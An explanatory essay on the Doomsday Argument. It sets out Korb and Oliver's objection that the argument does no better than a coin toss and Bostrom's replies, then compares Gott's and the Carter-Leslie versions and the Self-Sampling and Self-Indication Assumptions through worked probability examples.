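# Does the Doomsday Argument track the truth? Korb and Oliver's objection and Bostrom's reply

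## What does the Doomsday Argument claim?

The Doomsday Argument uses probability to estimate how many humans will ever live. It starts from a person's birth rank, meaning their place in the order of all human births, and concludes that humanity will probably end sooner than we had thought. In 1998 Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver objected in the philosophy journal *Mind* that people who reasoned this way would be right hardly more often than a coin toss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking* (1999), and again in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), that the reasoning does better than a coin toss and that most people who used it would be right if they made a looser guess.

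In *The Doomsday Argument*, the preceding chapter of the book, Bostrom (2002) writes that he thinks the argument ultimately fails, but that "it is crucial that it not be dismissed for the wrong reasons". By then he had come across more than a hundred objections, many of which contradicted one another.

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie heard rumours of it from the physicist Frank Tipler and published the first exposition in May 1989, according to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated bibliography. The physicist Holger Bech Nielsen published a version in the same year. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott came to the idea independently and published his version in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Gott's version differs from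 Carter and Leslie's in a way that matters a good deal for the dispute with Korb and Oliver, but both rest on the same analogy.

### From urns to birth ranks

Bostrom explains the analogy with two urns that look alike. One holds ten balls and the other a million, and the balls in each are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. You toss a fair coin to choose an urn, draw a ball from it at random, and find that it is number 7.

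Before the draw, the probability that you had chosen the ten-ball urn was 50 per cent. This is called the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before new evidence. Ball 7 has a one in ten chance of being drawn from the small urn and a one in a million chance of being drawn from the large one, so drawing it is 100,000 times more likely if you chose the small urn. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, you multiply the prior odds by that ratio. Even odds become 100,000 to 1 in favour of the small urn, a probability of about 99.999 per cent.

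People often object that any particular number is improbable when there are many balls, so drawing a 7 can hardly mean much. Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, answers that the only relevant fact about the number is that both urns contain it, so a 3 would have been equally good evidence. A number above ten, such as 11 or 500,000, would have shown for certain that you had the large urn. Since such a draw would lower the probability of the small urn to zero, a number of ten or below has to raise it for your probabilities before and after the draw to be consistent.

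In the Doomsday Argument, two possible human histories, one short and one long, take the place of the urns, and your birth rank takes the place of the number on the ball. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gives an estimate of about 117 billion births up to 2022, roughly the rank of a baby born today. Bostrom's book uses 60 billion. For more than 99 per cent of the time that humans have existed, demographers have no data, so neither figure is firm.

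Nobody drew you from an urn, of course. The Self-Sampling Assumption takes the place of the draw: it is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in your reference class. The reference class is simply the group from which you treat yourself as a sample. If that group is all humans, and N of them will ever live, then you had a chance of 1/N of having any given rank from 1 to N and no chance of a rank above N. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, arrive at the same 1/N within a framework of their own, and they point out that it requires no literal lottery. A contestant facing three closed doors can give each a probability of one third without believing that anyone hid the prize at random. Carter (2004), in *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, puts the idea as one of fairness between people: comparable individuals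 should get comparable weight, which makes an exceptionally early place in history unlikely. (A rival rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, on which your existing at all favours hypotheses with more observers, cancels the effect.)

The analogy has a weak spot, which Bostrom took more seriously in 2002 than in 1996. Someone who draws a ball does not know its number until they look, but nobody has ever been in that position about their birth rank. In 1996 Bostrom imagined a person in an isolation chamber who has forgotten when they live. He showed that such a person must shift towards the short history on learning that their rank is low, and thought it made no real difference that the rest of us knew our ranks all along. In the 2002 chapter he says that to force the conclusion on a sceptic, a doomsayer (his word for someone who accepts the argument) would have to describe a situation in which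 the sceptic has all their present evidence about wars and asteroids but no clue to their birth rank. He tries one with a million alien species and finds that it fails, because the sceptic would still know their place within the human species. He leaves the problem unresolved, so a sceptic who sees no reason to treat births like balls has not made a mistake in arithmetic.

The choice of reference class raises another problem. Leslie thought that you could draw its boundary more or less where you liked, and that including or excluding our three-armed descendants, for example, would just change the question you were asking. Bostrom replies with the class of everyone born on or after the day you were born. You are absurdly early in that class unless humanity ends almost at once. Leslie answered that the prior probability of the world ending in the week of your birth is too small for this to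 be alarming. That answer may be enough for this case, but it does not help with another of Bostrom's. Suppose you are sure that people who know that Watson and Crick discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does, and you give that event a 25 per cent chance of happening before 2100. You get one revised probability if you treat yourself as a random human and another if you treat yourself as a random member of the DNA-knowing group, although the prior and the event are the same.

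Brewer and colleagues, however, hold that the choice of reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is at least as large as the group you are asking about. That condition would rule out a class of only people who know about DNA when the question is about all humans. A wider class, such as the whole genus *Homo*, is allowed, but then the total in question is the total for the genus, and your rank within it is higher too.

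### Gott's version

Gott had the idea in 1969, in front of the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He assumed that he was seeing the Wall at a random point in its life and told a friend that it had a 50 per cent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

The same reasoning works with births in place of years. Suppose that N humans will ever live and that your rank n is a random place among them. Choose any number k greater than 1. The chance that you are in the first 1/k of all humans is about 1/k, so

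P(n ≥ N/k) ≈ 1 − 1/k.

But "n is at least N/k" and "N is at most kn" are the same statement, so

P(N ≤ kn) ≈ 1 − 1/k.

(The "about" is needed only because the number of people must be a whole number.) With a rank of 117 billion, there is an even chance that the total will be no more than 234 billion, a 90 per cent chance of no more than 1.17 trillion, and a 95 per cent chance of no more than 2.34 trillion. Gott himself usually supposes that we are in the middle 95 per cent of the sequence, which means that the number of future births is between 1/39 and 39 times the number of past births. For the rank of 60 billion in Bostrom's book, that gives between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion births still to come.

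Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, identifies an unjustified step in this argument. In the first formula, n is random and N is fixed, but Gott applies the second to an unknown N when n is already known. Probability theory doesn't justify moving from one to the other without a prior for N. Gott's rule does follow from one particular prior, in which the probability of each total N is proportional to 1/N. Multiplying this prior by the 1/N from self-sampling makes the probability of each total from n upwards proportional to 1/N². The share of that probability above kn is then exactly 1/k.

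Gott accepts this reconstruction. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), he illustrates it with an old problem about a traveller who arrives in a strange town and sees a tram numbered 100. On the 1/N prior, there is a 50 per cent chance that the town has at least 200 trams and a 10 per cent chance that it has at least 1,000, which matches Gott's rule. He argues that this prior is right for somebody who has no idea of the scale involved, and that we are in that position about our own species because we have no records of how long other intelligent species last.

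This is hard to accept. Caves points out that the rule gives a woman at her 50th birthday party a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Gott would reply that we have better data for human lifespans, and he agrees that forecasts from such data can be more precise than his. But we aren't in the traveller's position with humanity either, even though we have no actuarial table for intelligent species. As Bostrom objects, we know a great deal that bears on how long humanity will last, and Gott's rule leaves all of it out.

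### The Carter-Leslie version

Leslie leaves the prior open. You first estimate the chances of a short and a long human future from ordinary evidence about nuclear war, germ warfare, asteroids and so on, and only then take your birth rank into account. Bostrom's worked example has just two hypotheses: either 200 billion humans will ever live, or 200 trillion will. Say that the ordinary evidence gives the smaller total a prior of 5 per cent and the larger one 95 per cent. Your rank is 60 billion. By the Self-Sampling Assumption, the chance of having that rank is one in 200 billion if the total is small and one in 200 trillion if it is large. Bayes' theorem then gives

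P(small total, given your rank) = (0.05 × 1/200 billion) ÷ (0.05 × 1/200 billion + 0.95 × 1/200 trillion)

= 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95/1,000)

≈ 0.98.

So the probability of the smaller total has risen from 5 per cent to about 98 per cent. The whole shift comes from the factor of 1,000, the ratio of the two totals. Any rank up to 200 billion gives the same result, whether it is Bostrom's 60 billion, today's 117 billion or the rank of the first human. A rank above 200 billion would have ruled out the smaller total. In Gott's version, by contrast, going from 60 to 117 billion nearly doubles every bound.

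The result depends on the prior and on which totals you compare. If the small total has a prior of 0.1 per cent, its probability rises to about 50 per cent. If the prior is still 5 per cent but the rival total is 400 billion, the factor is only 2, and the probability rises to about 9.5 per cent. The shift also occurs with more than two possible totals. Bostrom takes an example from Korb and Oliver with 2,048 equally probable totals, from 1 billion to 2,048 billion, and a rank of 60 billion. The expected total still drops by nearly half, to 562 billion.

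The Doomsday Argument shifts the probability of how many humans will ever be born, so predicting a date for the end of humanity requires further assumptions about how many people will be alive in the meantime. Carter suggested that the argument could point to either a catastrophe fairly soon or a gradual decline in population that starts even sooner but could last a long time. Bostrom adds that our descendants might change so much that they no longer belong in the reference class, in which case the human era would end early without anyone having to die.

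People who accept the two versions can make very different predictions. Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, gives humanity about one chance in a billion of colonising the galaxy, because colonisation would multiply our numbers by about a billion and so place us in the first billionth of all humans. His estimate does not depend on any view about space technology or war. Leslie believes firmly in the Doomsday Argument but, as Bostrom reports, still put the chance of colonisation at 70 per cent.

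Leslie's 70 per cent is far higher than the calculation in the example above would give. His prior for extinction within 200 years was about 5 per cent, and in the example a prior of 5 per cent for the small total leaves the large one with only 2 per cent. To reach 70 per cent for the large total, he would have had to start at about 99.96 per cent. The most likely explanation is that he did not apply the shift at full strength. Leslie thinks the argument is much weaker if the world is indeterministic, so that there is no fact yet about how many humans there will be. Bostrom disagrees with him about that.

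Still, a low birth rank alone does not commit Leslie to a particular forecast, and this affects how we could check his reasoning against the facts. Gott's rule alone yields the guess "The total will be at most twice my rank," which will turn out true or false. Leslie's version yields such a guess only with a prior, and two doomsayers with different priors can make opposite guesses from the same rank.

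## Does the argument do no better than a coin toss?

In *A refutation of the Doomsday Argument*, Korb and Oliver (1998) test the guess that the total number of humans will be at most twice your own rank by counting how often it comes true. They start from what they call the Targeting Truth principle, which is that a good inductive method (a way of reaching conclusions that go beyond the evidence) must, in this world, guide us to the truth better than flipping a coin. This is a weak requirement, and Bostrom accepts it as reasonable.

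Korb and Oliver's example, which Bostrom quotes in his reply, is a population that died out after 1,000 people. Each person in turn guesses that the total will be at most twice their own rank. The first 499 people are wrong, since even person 499 guesses at most 998. Person 500 guesses at most 1,000, which is right, and everyone after that is right too. Korb and Oliver call 501 right guesses and 499 wrong ones "a lousy track record for an inductive inference schema" and conclude that something is very wrong with this form of inference.

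Korb and Oliver set out to refute Carter and Leslie, but the guess in their example comes from Gott's rule. An early draft of Bostrom's reply quotes an aside in which Korb and Oliver say they will later justify choosing a factor of two, so they could see that the choice needed justification.

### Two times the rank, or three

Bostrom first points out that 501 out of 1,000 is better than chance, so the argument does not violate the principle. This is true but matters little, because a thousand people tossing coins would get 501 or more right about 49 per cent of the time. The whole advantage comes from person 500, whose upper limit happens to equal the total. If everyone had guessed "less than twice my rank" instead, 500 would have been right and 500 wrong.

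His main point is about the choice of guess. In a bet at even odds you win as much as you stake, so you should take it only if you think you are more likely to win than to lose. "At most twice my rank" is, as Bostrom puts it, "the most stringent hypothesis" that the doomsayers would back at even odds. In other words, Korb and Oliver test the method at exactly the point where its users expect to gain almost nothing. With a looser guess, the same people using the same method do much better:

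| Guess about the total | First person to be right, out of 1,000 | Number right out of 1,000 | Number right out of 1,000,000 | Confidence under Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1.5 times my rank | 667th | 334 | 333,334 | 33.3% |
| At most 2 times | 500th | 501 | 500,001 | 50% |
| At most 3 times | 334th | 667 | 666,667 | 66.7% |
| At most 10 times | 100th | 901 | 900,001 | 90% |
| At most 30 times | 34th | 967 | 966,667 | 96.7% |

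Bostrom mentions the bounds of three and thirty times without working them out. If people tossed a coin to decide whether the total was above or below three times their rank, they would be right half the time on average, so about 500 would be right, compared with 667 of the doomsayers. The proportions hold for a population of any size, because a bound of k times the rank fails only for people in the first 1/k of it.

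The last column of the table shows why 501 out of 1,000 is not a bad record. A method is calibrated if the claims it makes with a given confidence are true in that proportion of cases. If a weather forecaster is good at her job, it rains on about half the days to which she gives a 50 per cent chance of rain. Nobody would call those forecasts no better than a coin toss, and we would trust her less if it rained on nine-tenths of those days. The guess "at most twice my rank" is also calibrated, since it is made with 50 per cent confidence and is right about 50 per cent of the time.

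Calibration alone is a low standard, though. In a town where it rains on half the days, a forecaster who said "50 per cent" every morning would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A guesser can also be right more often by claiming less. "The total is at least my rank" is true for all 1,000 people, but they learn nothing from it. So the 967 correct guesses support the doomsayers only if a bound of thirty times the rank is still informative. For humanity it is, because a rank of 117 billion gives a bound of about 3.5 trillion people, which would rule out almost any future in which we settle the galaxy.

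Gelman and Robert (2010), in *Not only defended but also applied*, accept this kind of track record and still think the argument is silly. They regard it as a classical confidence interval, which is a recipe for producing ranges that contain the true value in a stated proportion of uses. If you applied the argument to thousands of past populations, each time from a randomly chosen rank, its 95 per cent ranges would contain the true total 95 per cent of the time. But this average over many uses does not imply a 95 per cent chance that the range is right in a particular case, least of all when we know other things about that case. Gelman and Robert think the Bayesian versions of the argument try and fail to get from the average to the particular case, though they refer readers to other people's papers for the detailed criticism. If they are right, the mistake is in applying the method's track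 record to one's own case, and Korb and Oliver were wrong to criticise the record itself.

Bostrom also replies that Korb and Oliver's doomsayers use only their ranks, when they could and should also use everything else they know. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* he says this would let them do even better. That depends on how good their other information is. Suppose the people in the example know the total will be either 1,000 or 1,000,000, and they reason as Leslie does. If they start by giving the smaller total a 5 per cent chance, their low ranks raise this to 98 per cent, and all 1,000 of them guess right. If they start at 0.05 per cent, it rises only to 33 per cent, and all 1,000 wrongly guess a million. So Leslie's version is not guaranteed a good record in a given population, whereas the arithmetic guarantees one for Gott's.

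### The 1999 rejoinder

Korb and Oliver answered in *Comment on Nick Bostrom's 'the doomsday argument is alive and kicking'* (1999). According to Bostrom's book, which quotes the passage, one of their two points was that a large enough population makes the advantage over random guessing as small as you like.

Korb and Oliver are right about their own example, the guess that the total population is at most twice one's rank. In a population of a million, 500,001 people are right and 499,999 are wrong, so the advantage over a coin toss shrinks from a tenth of a percentage point in a population of a thousand to a ten-thousandth. However large the population, the guess never gains more than one person over an even split. But with a bound of three times the rank, 66.7 per cent of people are right whether the population is a thousand or a million. Bostrom answers that the rejoinder misses his point,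 and he is right, because it works only against the one guess that he had already said was bound to do little better than chance.

The other point is about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that you consider fair individually but that together lose you money whatever happens. Suppose you think there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance of no rain. You should then be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 60p for another that pays £1 if it doesn't. If you buy both, you spend £1.20 and are certain to get back only £1. Philosophers use such cases to argue that your probabilities must follow the rules of probability, which yours break here because they add up to 120 per cent instead of 100.

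Korb and Oliver say that the certain loss in these arguments matters because it reveals a fault in the beliefs behind the bets, and that people misunderstand the arguments if they think it must be sensible to accept every bet. Likewise, they say, doomsayers cannot defend themselves by turning down the bet on twice their rank and accepting only those that seem to give them a large advantage, because "their principles are advising them wrongly".

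Bostrom replies that, as far as he can understand this objection, it fails. The victim of a Dutch book is certain to lose money, but Korb and Oliver's doomsayers make a profit as a group. If each of the 1,000 people bets £1 at even odds that the total number of people is at most twice their own rank, the group finishes £2 ahead. If they bet that the total is at most three times their rank, the group finishes £334 ahead.

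This answer passes over a fair point in Korb and Oliver's remark, which is that we should judge a set of principles by everything it implies, including what its followers would rather not act on. But the doomsayers' principles imply that the first bet is about fair, and a gain of £2 on total stakes of £1,000 is very close to break-even. The principles would be wrong here only if guesses the doomsayers made with 50 per cent confidence came true much more or much less often than half the time.

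### People who guessed too early

The 499 people who guessed wrong in the example were the first 499 born. This suggests the more familiar objection that a Cro-Magnon, an early modern human in Europe, could have used the Doomsday Argument and would have been badly wrong.

Bostrom agrees that a Cro-Magnon could have used the argument, "provided Cro-Magnon minds could grasp the relevant concepts", and that the resulting predictions would have failed. But Bostrom thinks it unfair to reject a probabilistic method because it misleads people in exceptional circumstances. If every human guesses "I am not in the first tenth of humanity", 90 per cent of them will be right. (Whether a majority of all humans is the right thing to count is a separate question.) He claims only that the method's potential to mislead some people isn't enough to settle whether it is optimal.

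His undated *FAQ*, written from a doomsayer's point of view, goes further. It describes the misled minority as "just unlucky" and says that using the Doomsday Argument maximises the fraction of people who are right. This is too strong, and the more cautious wording in the book is better. If everyone guesses that the total is at least their own rank, everyone is right, so a guess that is wrong for the first tenth of people cannot maximise that fraction. Even among informative guesses, "I am not in the last tenth" is also right for 90 per cent of people, and it implies that humanity will go on for a while.

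Brewer and colleagues defend the early human's reasoning by comparing it with ordinary statistics. If you draw a hundred numbers from a distribution whose true average is 0, you could, by extraordinary bad luck, get a sample whose average is 10. Your conclusion would then be far from the truth even if you calculated it correctly. They also imagine someone born in Monaco who knows nothing about countries' populations and starts out treating every possible division of the world's people among countries as equally likely. Knowing only their birthplace, this person should think it 75 per cent likely that Monaco has more people than the United States. They would be wrong, but only about four people in a million are born in Monaco.

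In most statistical problems, a misleading sample is only a possibility. Brewer and colleagues note that in problems like the Doomsday Argument, someone actually gets one. Cro-Magnons did, and people in Monaco do. This makes the failures more vivid, but no more common than the method allows for.

Korb and Oliver give a version of the early human example about someone alive today. They ask you to number the minutes of your life from the moment you first realised that the argument might apply to your own lifespan. In the first of those minutes, they say, "you should expect to die before you finish reading this article". Gott's rule, which guesses twice the time so far, does give a guess of that kind. But if you live another 40 years, the guess will be too low for the first 20 years and high enough for the last 20, the same pattern as in the example of the 1,000 people.

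Bostrom answers that a doomsayer should start from the ordinary chance of dying in the next half hour, which is so small that even a large upward shift would leave it small. He also thinks no shift is needed, because the minutes of other people's lives count too, and we know roughly how many people live long lives and how many live short ones. Any given minute is more likely to belong to a long life than to a short one, and this cancels the improbability of finding yourself so early in a long one.

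### Wrong at most times?

In August 1998 people on an internet mailing list put the complaint in terms of time. Damien Sullivan was bothered that the argument was "wrong at most moments in time", since the members of a species that lasts 100 million years could conclude throughout that time that they were about to die out. Hal Finney (1998), a programmer on the list, had written earlier that day that most members of most species who use the argument are correct, because most of them are about halfway along. He later explained that he meant halfway along a list of all the members, not halfway through the species' time on Earth. His claim holds only if "about halfway" covers more than the middle half of the list, since that contains exactly half of the members.

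Bostrom answered with an example in a message headed *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?* (1998). He took Sullivan's species, which lasts 100 million years, and supposed that its numbers stay constant, since any date depends on future population. Members who want to be 97.5 per cent confident conclude that the species will last at most 40 times as long as it already has. After one million years, they predict a total of at most 40 million, which is wrong. From 2.5 million years on, their limit is at least 100 million, which is right. They are therefore wrong for 2.5 million years and right for the remaining 97.5 million.

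If they want only 50 per cent confidence, they are wrong for the first 50 million years. But they are never in the position that Sullivan described, because after 10 million years they guess that the species will be gone by year 20 million, which is not imminent. Two days later, in the same discussion, Bostrom wrote that the argument predicts doom in the near future only if you think the population has been growing or will grow. If the population is constant, you should expect the species to last about as long again as it already has, other things being equal.

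An online essay, *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity*, illustrates how much this matters with an imagined person in 1965 who thinks that 60 billion people have been born so far and that there are 120 million births a year, growing by 2 per cent annually. On those assumptions, the next 60 billion births take until 2085. If births had stayed at 120 million a year, they would have taken 500 years, until 2465, even though the rank and the bound on the total are the same.

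### Why the record so far is a biased test

The essay also works out what people in earlier centuries would have predicted, and we can now check some of their guesses. About 25 billion people had been born by 2000 BC, so a farmer in Mesopotamia would have guessed a total of at most 50 billion. The count had already passed that by AD 180, when it was 58.3 billion. A rice grower in China at that time would have guessed at most 116.6 billion. The essay calculates that the count would reach this total in AD 3210 if births stayed at the level of AD 180. But births rose enormously, and the Population Reference Bureau's estimate for 2022 was already about 117 billion, so on these figures that guess has recently failed too, more than a thousand years before that date. A farmer in Europe in AD 1200 would have guessed at most 163 billion. The count hasn't reached that total yet, but at the present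 rate of about 132 million births a year it will in around 340 years.

The record looks terrible, with two failures, no successes and one guess still undecided. A looser bound of ten times the rank would have left all three guesses undecided. But no upper bound on the total could have had a success by now, because such a guess can be proved right only after humanity ends, when nobody would be left to record it. It can be proved wrong earlier, as soon as enough people have been born. Korb and Oliver could produce a complete score only because they imagined a population that had already died out.

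Suppose that 117 billion people have been born and that each guessed that the total number of humans ever born would be at most twice their own birth rank. The guesses of the first 58.5 billion have failed, and those of the other 58.5 billion are undecided. If humanity ended today, all the undecided guesses would be right, so half of all the guesses would have succeeded. If humanity continues, some of the undecided guesses will fail, but new people will add their own, and at any later date half of the guesses will have failed and half will be undecided. If the bound is ten times the rank instead, a tenth will have failed and the rest will be undecided. These proportions are the same whether humanity has a hundred years left or a hundred million, so they cannot be evidence about how long it will last.

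But the bias favors people who predict a long future. Suppose all 117 billion people born so far had guessed that they were not in the last tenth of all humans. About 105 billion of them would already be right, and none of the rest could be proved wrong until humanity ends.

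## Whose correct guesses should count?

In his reply to Korb and Oliver, Bostrom counts correct guesses across a whole population, from the first person to the last. But each person who uses the Doomsday Argument already knows their own rank. We need a reason to think the group's success rate bears on that one person's guess.

### Prisoners and emeralds

In some cases, the number of people who would guess correctly clearly bears on what each of them should believe. Bostrom describes one in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*. A hundred prisoners sit in a hundred cells, of which 90 are blue on the outside and ten are red. They all know this, but none can see the colour of their own cell. If they all bet on blue, 90 of them win. If they each toss a coin to choose a colour, about 50 win. So it seems that each prisoner should be 90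 per cent confident of being in a blue cell.

Bostrom warns that the number of winners doesn't prove this by itself. If a list happened to give the right colour for each prisoner by name, all 100 would win by following it, but they have no way of telling it from the many wrong lists. Being completely certain of blue would also produce 90 winners, but it would be foolish, because a prisoner who was certain would accept a bet on blue at any odds. The case for 90 per cent is that it uses the information the prisoners have. It is also the only shared level of confidence at which an outsider can't arrange bets that are sure to lose the group money.

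Leslie gives similar cases. In one, three people each receive an emerald, and some centuries later 5,000 other people each receive one. You have an emerald but don't know which century you are in. If everyone with an emerald bets on the later century, 5,000 win and three lose. In another, somebody plans to raise three people of one sex and, many centuries later, 5,000 of the other. You are one of these people and know that you are female. Leslie thinks you should conclude that the large batch is almost certainly the female one, because if everyone bets that the large batch is their own sex, only three lose. The Doomsday Argument needs this kind of reasoning to work for people who live centuries apart, and in these cases it seems to work.

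But Bostrom points out that the number of people in these cases is the same whatever the answer is. There are 100 prisoners whichever cell you are in, and 5,003 people in the two batches whichever sex the larger batch is. In the Doomsday Argument, the number of people is what we are trying to find out.

### When the total is unknown

Suppose that a fair coin decides whether 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live. Everyone among the first 200 billion guesses that the total is the small one. Anyone born later knows that it is the large one. How often people are right depends on whom we count:

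| People counted | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the small history | 200 billion | 0 | 100% |
| Everyone in the large history | 199.8 trillion | 200 billion | 99.9% |
| The first 200 billion of both histories, pooled | 200 billion | 200 billion | 50% |
| Early people found by tossing the coin and then picking someone at random, in 2,000 tries | about 1,000 | about 1 | 99.9% |

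If we count everyone, as Bostrom's reply does, at least 99.9 per cent of people are right whichever history happens. But in the large history, all the correct guesses come from people born too late to be in any doubt about which history they are in. The first 200 billion people, the only ones who have to guess, are all wrong. In any single history, the early people, including you, are either all right or all wrong.

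The doomsayers have no advantage in the total number of correct guesses. If the early people guessed "large" instead of "small", nobody would be right in the small history and all 200 trillion would be right in the large one. That makes 200 trillion correct guesses across both histories, the same total as when the early people guess "small". The doomsayers do better only if we calculate the percentage who are right in each history and weight the two percentages equally, although the large history has a thousand times as many people.

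Counting the early people of both histories together removes the advantage. Each history has one person at every rank up to 200 billion, and one of the two people at each rank guesses correctly. This count matches the Self-Indication Assumption, which gives more weight to histories with more people.

The advantage returns in the last row. Half of the 2,000 picks come from the small history, where every person picked is early and right. The other half come from the large history, where only about one pick in a thousand is an early person. So of roughly 1,001 early people picked, 1,000 are right. The Doomsday Argument depends on this way of counting, which matches the Self-Sampling Assumption.

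Armstrong (2021), in *Anthropics*, argues that these assumptions are correct answers to different questions about proportions. In his example, the world is equally likely to contain 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 people, who live in numbered rooms. In every world that has people, 90 per cent of them are outside the first tenth. But only the two largest worlds have a room 100. In the world of 100 its occupant is the last person, well outside the first tenth, and in the world of 1,000 its occupant is just inside it. So only half of the people in room 100 are outside the first tenth. Both figures are right, but if you know that you are in room 100, it is hard to see why you should prefer the 90 per cent.

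In an earlier post, *Solving the Doomsday argument* (2019), Armstrong compares the random pick to a time traveller choosing someone from the whole of human history. If the traveller chooses you, that is bad news about humanity's future. Since no time traveller has chosen us, Armstrong concludes that the Doomsday Argument fails. This conclusion is premature. The prisoners should be 90 per cent confident of blue even if nobody assigned them to their cells by lot, so a doomsayer can say that the Self-Sampling Assumption doesn't need a real draw either. The counts show what each assumption amounts to, but we still have to decide which one to use.

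### Civilisations that really exist

Bostrom agrees that the doomsday shift disappears if both kinds of history exist. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* he imagines a million small civilisations of 200 billion people each and a million large ones of 200 trillion each. You know that humanity is one of these civilisations, but not whether it is small or large.

If ordinary evidence gives a 5 per cent chance that humanity is small, the odds are 1 to 19. A person picked at random from all the civilisations is 1,000 times more likely to be human if humanity is large, so taking into account that you are human changes the odds to 1 to 19,000. You are also among the first 200 billion humans, which is certain if humanity is small and has a chance of one in a thousand if it is large. This returns the odds to 1 to 19, so the ordinary prior was right. Someone who forgot about the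 aliens and treated themselves as a random human would have mistakenly raised the 5 per cent to 98 per cent.

Bostrom calls the rule that prevents this mistake the no-outsider requirement. It says that when you treat yourself as a random sample, you must include everyone in your reference class. Leslie rejects the requirement, and Bostrom thinks he is wrong to. Merely suspecting that aliens exist doesn't remove the shift, because you also have to know what proportion of civilisations are small. If you don't, your low rank is evidence that small civilisations are more common than you thought, which makes it more likely that ours is one.

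So the dispute is about histories that might have happened but didn't. The physicist Ken Olum illustrates this with an example in which God tosses a coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. By the Self-Sampling Assumption, the probability of heads is now about 99 per cent. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) says it is 50 per cent. If God had created both groups, everyone would agree that someone with your room number was equally likely to be in either, and Olum argues that we should treat possible people in the same way as actual ones.

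He also finds a difficulty for Leslie. If God tosses the coin many times and creates a group each time, there will almost certainly be many groups of both sizes, and the doomsday shift disappears. Leslie accepts this, and says that in cases like the single toss we should not work out probabilities by asking which bets would win most if the experiment were repeated forever. But he defended his conclusion about the emeralds by asking which bet would produce the most winners. He can hold both views if he counts only winners within one history, but he then needs a reason for leaving out winners in other histories.

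### Is your existence evidence?

The Self-Indication Assumption puts Olum's view into a formula. Let P(N) be the prior for a total of N people. Your existence multiplies it by N, because a history with twice as many people has twice as many places for you. Your rank n then multiplies it by 1/N, as in the Doomsday Argument. For any total that is at least n,

P(N, given that you exist with rank n) ∝ P(N) × N × 1/N = P(N).

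Your rank still rules out totals smaller than itself, but the odds between the remaining totals are what they were before.

*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), by the statistician Radford Neal, has an example that makes the extra factor of N look like common sense. A sailor stays with one woman in each of two ports and tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two. If it lands heads, he has a child only with the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook that he hasn't read. If it lands tails, he has one with each. You are his child, and you haven't seen the guidebook either. You were certain to be born if the coin landed tails but had only a one in two chance if it landed heads, so the probability that you have a half-sibling is two thirds. Your mother, who would have existed either way, would give the same probability.

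Now suppose the guidebook lists your port first. You would have been born whatever the coin did, so the probability that you have a half-sibling falls back to a half. Learning that you have a low birth rank has a similar effect. Your existence made a larger total number of people more probable, but your rank exists whether the total is large or small, so learning it cancels that increase.

But a doomsayer can accept what Neal says about the sailor's child. In a parallel puzzle, Neal shows that the Self-Sampling Assumption gives almost the same answer as the Self-Indication Assumption if the reference class includes everybody else in the world. One extra child hardly changes the size of that class. The Doomsday Argument differs because the size of the whole class is in question, and no large group of bystanders exists whichever hypothesis is true.

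Bostrom objects that you are a sample from the people who actually exist, not from everyone who might have existed. He imagines a messenger who chooses a possible person at random and checks whether that person exists. If the messenger reported that the person exists, that would be evidence of a large population, because the messenger could have reported the opposite. Bostrom argues that your own existence isn't evidence of this kind, because you could never have found out that you didn't exist.

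Olum answers with the case of an experimenter who tosses a coin to decide whether to pick ten or a thousand people at random from a large pool of volunteers. If you are picked, that is good evidence that she picked a thousand. If she had promised you a place whatever happened, you would learn nothing about the coin from being there. Bostrom in effect treats our existence like the promised place. Olum points out that the experimenter can promise places to only ten people, since there may be only ten places, whereas everybody God creates is in the same position as you. This is a good reason to doubt that existence is like a promised place, but it doesn't show that there is anything like a pool of possible people waiting to be created, which the comparison with the random pick also requires.

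### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's best-known thought experiment against the Self-Indication Assumption is set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of everything to two, which they consider equally plausible. On the first, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and on the second, a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory has a trillion times more observers and so, by the Self-Indication Assumption, is a trillion times more likely.

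Birth rank can't cancel this preference, because nobody knows their rank among all the observers in the universe. Monton (2002) argues in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank* that the Doomsday Argument works without that knowledge, but Bradley (2005) defends Bostrom on this point in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*. Bostrom adds that if there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers, the assumption would make us certain that it does, and he thinks we can't settle an open question in cosmology by noticing that we exist.

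Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the two theories were equally likely to begin with, but he suggests that they might not have been. You will probably refuse a stranger who asks for a dollar today and promises you ten tomorrow. You will also refuse if he promises ten million, so your trust in him must fall at least as fast as his promises grow. Perhaps a theory should likewise lose probability in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, which would cancel the trillion-to-one advantage the philosopher gives to the larger universe.

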